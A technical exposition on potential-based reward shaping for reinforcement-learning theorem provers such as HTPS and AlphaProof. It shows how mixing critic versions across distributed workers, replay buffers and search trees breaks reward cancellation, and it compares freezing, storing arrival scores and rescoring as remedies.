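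These experiments used Q-learning, and policy-gradient methods respond differently. GRPO on total returns removes the constant together with the starting offset. PPO's critic has to learn the constant, and until it does, a constant of −20 raises the weight of every tactic. With λ = 1, the only effect is added noise, which could be large.

With γ = 1, which most provers use, adding a constant to the potential affects only the last step. Müller and Kudenko's conditions then reduce to keeping the potential between the reward for failing on the last step and the reward for finishing a proof there. Finishing a proof then gives a positive shaped reward, and timing out gives a negative one.

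| Task reward | Last step, failure | Last step, proof | Suitable critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a proof, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | Probability from 0 to 1, as in HTPS |
| 1 for a proof, otherwise −1 | −1 | 1 | Score from −1 to 1, as in HunyuanProver |
| −1 per tactic | −1 | −1 | None |
| −1 per tactic, and −100 for failing | −101 | −1 | Minus the number of tactics left, up to 100 |

A mismatch between the critic's scale and the task reward's scale can reward failure on the last step. If a critic that scores from −1 to 1 is combined with the first task reward, a timeout in a state scored −0.6 gives the last tactic a shaped reward of 0.6. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result fixes this.

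For a step-counting critic with −1 per tactic, no constant added to the scores stops a timeout from earning more than a finished proof. A timeout in a state with score −30 earns −1 + 30 = 29 on the last tactic, while finishing a proof from a state with score −1 earns 0. Adding 64 to every score changes these rewards to −35 and −64, so the timeout still earns more. With a failure penalty of 100 instead of the constant, the timeout earns −71 and the finished proof still earns 0. With AlphaProof's branching return, a prover needs such a penalty anyway to learn from failures.

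With γ below 1, the scale also affects ordinary steps. At γ = 0.98, a useless tactic that leaves the score at −30 earns 0.6 in shaping reward, because the discount brings the next state's potential closer to zero. With a critic that scores from 0 to 1, the discount can instead penalize the prover for a small improvement. When `constructor` raises the score from 0.8 to 0.81, the shaping reward is 0.98 × 0.81 − 0.8, or about −0.006.

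## Distributed training and stored proof data: which critic version scores which state

In the GRPO example, two critic versions scored attempts at the same theorem. This would be normal in a large prover, which trains on many machines. Machines called workers search for proofs with copies of the network, while others called learners train the network on the results and send out new versions. A worker's copy is therefore usually slightly out of date, and it can change during an attempt. Learners also reuse data from attempts that ended many versions ago. A designer who uses the critic as a potential has to decide which version scores each state.

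### Workers, queues and buffers

For HTPS in Lean, Lample and colleagues used 32 learners and 200 workers, and each worker ran Lean on 48 processor cores. The learners kept training examples in two queues, one for the policy and one for the critic, and drew from them at random. When a queue was full, each new example replaced the oldest.

The workers reload the network every five minutes, or 288 times a day. On the first day of the Lean run, they attempted each of 327 training problems about 250 times. They therefore loaded a new version about as often as they attempted a given problem.

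In the Equations environment, Lample and colleagues compared workers that reloaded the policy and critic every five minutes, every hour, every six hours or never. The more often the workers reloaded, the faster the prover improved and the more identities it proved in the end. In Metamath, a prover that never reloaded levelled off at 66 per cent of the validation theorems, while one that reloaded had passed 74 per cent after seven days. Because the workers reloaded both models at once, these results don't show how much a fresh critic matters by itself.

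AlphaProof's single central learner stores proofs and disproofs as pairs of proof state and tactic. According to Hubert and colleagues, its buffer holds 60 million pairs in the main training phase and 20 million in test-time training. Each training step uses 4,096 pairs, 90% from the buffer and 10% from Mathlib. A million steps in the main phase therefore draw about 3.7 billion pairs from the buffer, roughly 60 times its capacity, so the learner can use the same pair repeatedly while the network changes.

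Some systems that train language models update the network in the middle of an attempt. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), workers pause briefly to load new weights and then continue the same text, so one answer may come from several versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that processors stand idle if every worker has to finish before an update. Updating immediately made training up to four times faster without reducing accuracy. *PipelineRL* (2025) reports that text generated by a mixture of versions stays close to what the newest version would have generated. A prover that writes whole proofs as text could be trained the same way.

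The choice of critic version affects the guarantee only if the critic's scores enter the reward, as they would with shaping.

### When the newest critic supplies both scores

The simplest code scores the old and new states with the newest critic after each tactic and takes the difference between the scores. Every reward then has the form the 1999 theorem requires, but the rewards may not cancel over the whole attempt.

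Let Φₜ be the critic version in force when the prover reaches state sₜ. The tactic that leads from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ receives

γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ).

The rule of Devlin and Kudenko would subtract Φₜ(sₜ), the score that sₜ had on arrival. For an attempt that ends at step N with a potential of zero, the discounted sum of the rewards is

Σ_(t=0)^(N−1) γ^t [γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ)].

The positive terms are the arrival scores of s₁ to s_(N−1), each with weight γ^t. The negative terms are the departure scores of s₀ to s_(N−1), with the same weights. Pairing the two scores of each state gives

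−Φ₁(s₀) + Σ_(t=1)^(N−1) γ^t [Φₜ(sₜ) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ)].

With a fixed critic, every bracket is zero. If the critic changes while the prover is in a state, that state's bracket remains. The remaining terms depend on which states the attempt passes through, so they can change the ranking of policies.

In the running example, the critic first scores the three states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose a new version that scores them 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 arrives while the prover is in the second state.

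| Tactic | Newest critic for both scores | Arrival score kept |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |
| `obtain` | 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| `exact` | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Sum | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The second state scored 0.5 on arrival and 0.7 on departure, which lowers the return of any route through it by 0.2. Another proof could start with `rintro ⟨hp, hq⟩`, which combines the first two tactics and leads straight to the third state. If the new critic version arrives while the prover is at that state, this proof's return falls by only 0.1. With a task reward of 1, the two proofs have returns of 0.6 and 0.7, although both should have a return of 0.8.

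A critic that counts tactics can leave a larger residue. If its score for a state rises from −12 to −8 while the prover is in that state, the route's total reward falls by 4, the same as the penalty for four extra tactics.

The prover gains reward if a new critic version lowers a state's score while the prover is in that state. In the earlier example, the critic wrongly scores a dead end 0.9, and the prover receives 0.7 for entering it from a start state with score 0.2. If a new version lowers the dead end's score to 0.4 before the timeout, the prover loses only 0.4 at the timeout and keeps 0.3 of the reward from the critic's mistake. A policy that proves the theorem 40 per cent of the time, through states whose scores don't change, has an average return of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the dead end ranks higher.

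Updating the critic less often doesn't reduce the average residue. Suppose a state's score rises by 0.01 per minute of training and the prover spends half a minute in that state. With updates every five minutes, one visit in ten overlaps an update and loses 0.05. With hourly updates, one visit in 120 overlaps an update, but it loses 0.6. The average loss per visit is 0.005 in both cases. This loss grows with the time an attempt takes, so rising scores favour fast attempts and falling scores favour slow ones.

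### Stored steps with one or two new scores

The question of which critic version should score a state comes up again each time a learner uses stored data. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two easily confused ways of updating an old shaping reward.

In the first, the code replaces one of the two scores and keeps the other. This can happen if a buffer stores the score of the state where the step began, while the learner evaluates the next state afresh. If the new scores are for the states where steps arrive, the sum for a stored attempt is

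−Φ_old(s₀) + Σ_(t=1)^(N−1) γ^t [Φ_new(sₜ) − Φ_old(sₜ)].

Every intermediate state whose score has risen now adds a bonus, and a longer proof can collect more of them.

In the second case, the code uses a single critic version to recompute the scores of the states before and after every step. The stored attempt then has the return it would have had if that version had been the potential throughout, so the 1999 theorem applies.

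The table compares the two methods on the short proof and the earlier detour through `by_contra`. The detour's two extra states had scores of 0.3 and 0.6, which the new critic version raises to 0.5 and 0.8.

| Scores used | Short proof | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Both old | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Old on departure, new on arrival | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Both new | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The detour receives 0.4 more reward than the short proof when the two scores come from different critic versions, and a learner with a success reward would come to prefer it. The proofs should tie, and they do when both scores come from the same version.

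*Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) applies the consistent approach to everything a learner stores, not only to shaping rewards. It periodically freezes the network and uses it to recompute all the stored quantities, as if that network had produced the whole buffer.

Müller and Kudenko's pseudocode helps to answer the question that Bahrpeyma left open about their robot experiments, whether rescoring replaces one score or both. It stores each step's two states and a single combined reward, but not the separate scores. Since there is no old score to reuse, the code most likely computes both with the new version of the critic. In that case, the 1999 theorem covers each rescoring, and the 2012 theorem, which they cite, is not the relevant one.

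### The moving target

Consistent rescoring creates a new fixed-potential problem every time. These problems share a best policy but have different values. In the second state of the running example, a tactic that leads to a certain proof has a shaped value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the old critic and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 under the new one. The learner therefore has to lower its estimate by 0.2, even though the proof has not changed. If it corrects `obtain` before `by_contra`, the detour through `by_contra` looks 0.2 better relative to `obtain` than it should until both are corrected.

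Keeping the original scores doesn't remove this problem, because the same state then has different offsets in different stored attempts. This can make one of two equally good tactics look better, as with the drifting scores discussed earlier. Bahrpeyma therefore separates three properties: whether the scores cancel, whether the buffer preserves the reward the prover originally received, and whether the learner's target stays fixed. Storing both original scores ensures the first two but not the third, and the invariance theorems cover only the first.

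The designer could keep the target fixed by adding each state's score back to it. But the learner would then be estimating unshaped returns, and shaping would no longer affect the learner.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a target network, the delayed copy that many value-learning methods keep, reduces the drift caused by the learner's own updates. When the potential changes, the delay can add an error. After rescoring, the correct value of `obtain` is 0.3. The shaping reward for this step is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, but the delayed copy still values the third state at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the learner's target is 0.4 until the copy is updated. Bahrpeyma therefore advises updating the target network on the same schedule as the potential, and warns that returns summed over several steps must not mix incompatible versions.

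*BRACE* (2026) measures how far a critic lags behind its target when it trains on old data, in experiments on mathematics problems without shaping. The average gap was 0.114 when the data was five versions old and 0.219 at fifteen versions. From twenty to fifty versions, it stayed between about 0.18 and 0.23. The gap stopped growing because the method limits how strongly old data can affect the target. A similar limit might help a shaped prover, but it would not restore a cancellation broken by mixing scores from different critic versions.

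### Three remedies

A designer can avoid the residue by freezing the critic for each attempt, keeping the score each state had on arrival, or rescoring whole attempts with one version.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the critic during each attempt | 1999 theorem, for each attempt | Older scores in long attempts, and sometimes a second copy of the network |
| Keep the arrival score | 2012 theorem, for each attempt | One stored number per state, and many versions in the buffer |
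| Rescore whole attempts | 1999 theorem, for each version | More critic evaluations, and values that shift at each rescoring |

A worker can keep its weights frozen during an attempt without making the other workers stop. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a worker already generating a small batch of answers finishes it before loading new weights, while the others continue. A designer could also freeze only the critic and let the policy change during the attempt. But HTPS and AlphaProof each use one network for both, so the worker would need a second copy of it. For AlphaProof's 3 billion parameters, the copy would take up to 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

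The poor results of six-hourly updates in HTPS are not strong evidence against freezing the critic for one attempt, because that freeze is so short. They are stronger evidence against Bahrpeyma's related proposal to hold the potential fixed for longer and then clear or reweight the buffer. Clearing the buffer also discards data the learner could have reused. However, the proposal would freeze only the potential, so the policy could still update as often as before.

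Keeping arrival scores requires the least computation. Two four-byte scores for each of AlphaProof's 60 million stored pairs would take less than half a gigabyte. Systems whose networks change during training already keep similar records. *Motif 3* (2026) labels each attempt with the version that generated it and discards attempts more than one training step old. *Li²SAO* (2026) records each token's probability under the version that wrote it, because the version can change within an attempt. These probabilities let a learner correct for changes in the policy, but they can't correct a shaping reward that combines scores from different critic versions. A prover could store the critic's score in the same record.

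Rescoring AlphaProof's full buffer would require running the critic on at least 60 million states, the number in about 14,600 training batches. Doing this every thousand training steps would take far more critic evaluations than training does. If the learner uses only one proof step at a time, the code can instead rescore the two states of each step when the learner draws it. The buffer must then also store the next state and mark every state that ends an episode, so that its potential stays at zero.

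Rescoring takes little compute and is probably the best choice for a policy-gradient prover that uses each attempt once. The learner needs the rewards only after an attempt ends, so the code can score all the attempt's states then, with one critic version. Using that version for the whole group also fixes the GRPO problem. The critic must score the attempts before training on them. A critic that had memorised the results would score the theorem 1 after a lone successful attempt and 0 after a failed one, so success and failure would both have a shaped return of 0 (1 − 1 and 0 − 0).

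The choice between stored scores and rescoring is less clear for a learner with a large buffer. Using stored scores keeps the rewards as they were but leaves conflicting offsets in the data. Rescoring removes the conflict by giving every use of a state the same offset, but it changes all the values at once. Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of the two.

### Scores cached in a search tree

During a search, the second remedy can require almost no extra computation. In HTPS and AlphaProof, the critic scores a state when the search expands it, and that score feeds into the statistics that guide the search. AlphaProof keeps one tree for an entire proof attempt. If the network changes during the search, older states can keep scores from the old version while newly expanded states get scores from the new one.

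This mixture is harmless if the code uses the cached score both when the prover enters a state and when it leaves. Each state then keeps one score throughout the attempt, which is enough because a potential can be any function of the state. In the running example, the cached scores would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the shaping rewards would be 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9, which sum to −0.2. With this cache, the scores cancel even if the critic isn't frozen. The residue returns if the code uses the cached score on arrival but recomputes the score with the current critic on departure.

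Averages in the tree are less safe, because the search changes them even when the critic is frozen. In the earlier HTPS example, a second visit lowered a tactic's average value from 0.5 to 0.27, although no network had changed. If a goal's potential were the average value of its best tactic, the same drop between the prover's arrival and departure would leave a residue of 0.23 for any goal other than the theorem itself. To prevent this, the code has to record the average on arrival or use the critic's original score.

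Rescoring inside the tree is also risky. If the code updates only the states that the search revisits, a stored step can end up with one old score and one new one. Copying the finished attempt out of the tree and scoring the copy is simpler.

A prover that writes text also caches the network's intermediate results for the text so far. *Olmo 3* and *Motif 3* keep this cache when the weights change, so the workers don't have to reprocess the text. A critic that used the cache would combine old intermediate results with new weights, and its score might differ from either version's score. That score can still serve as a potential if the code records it when the critic produces it. Recomputing it later from a saved version may give a different number, so the designer should either keep the recorded score or rescore the whole attempt from the beginning.
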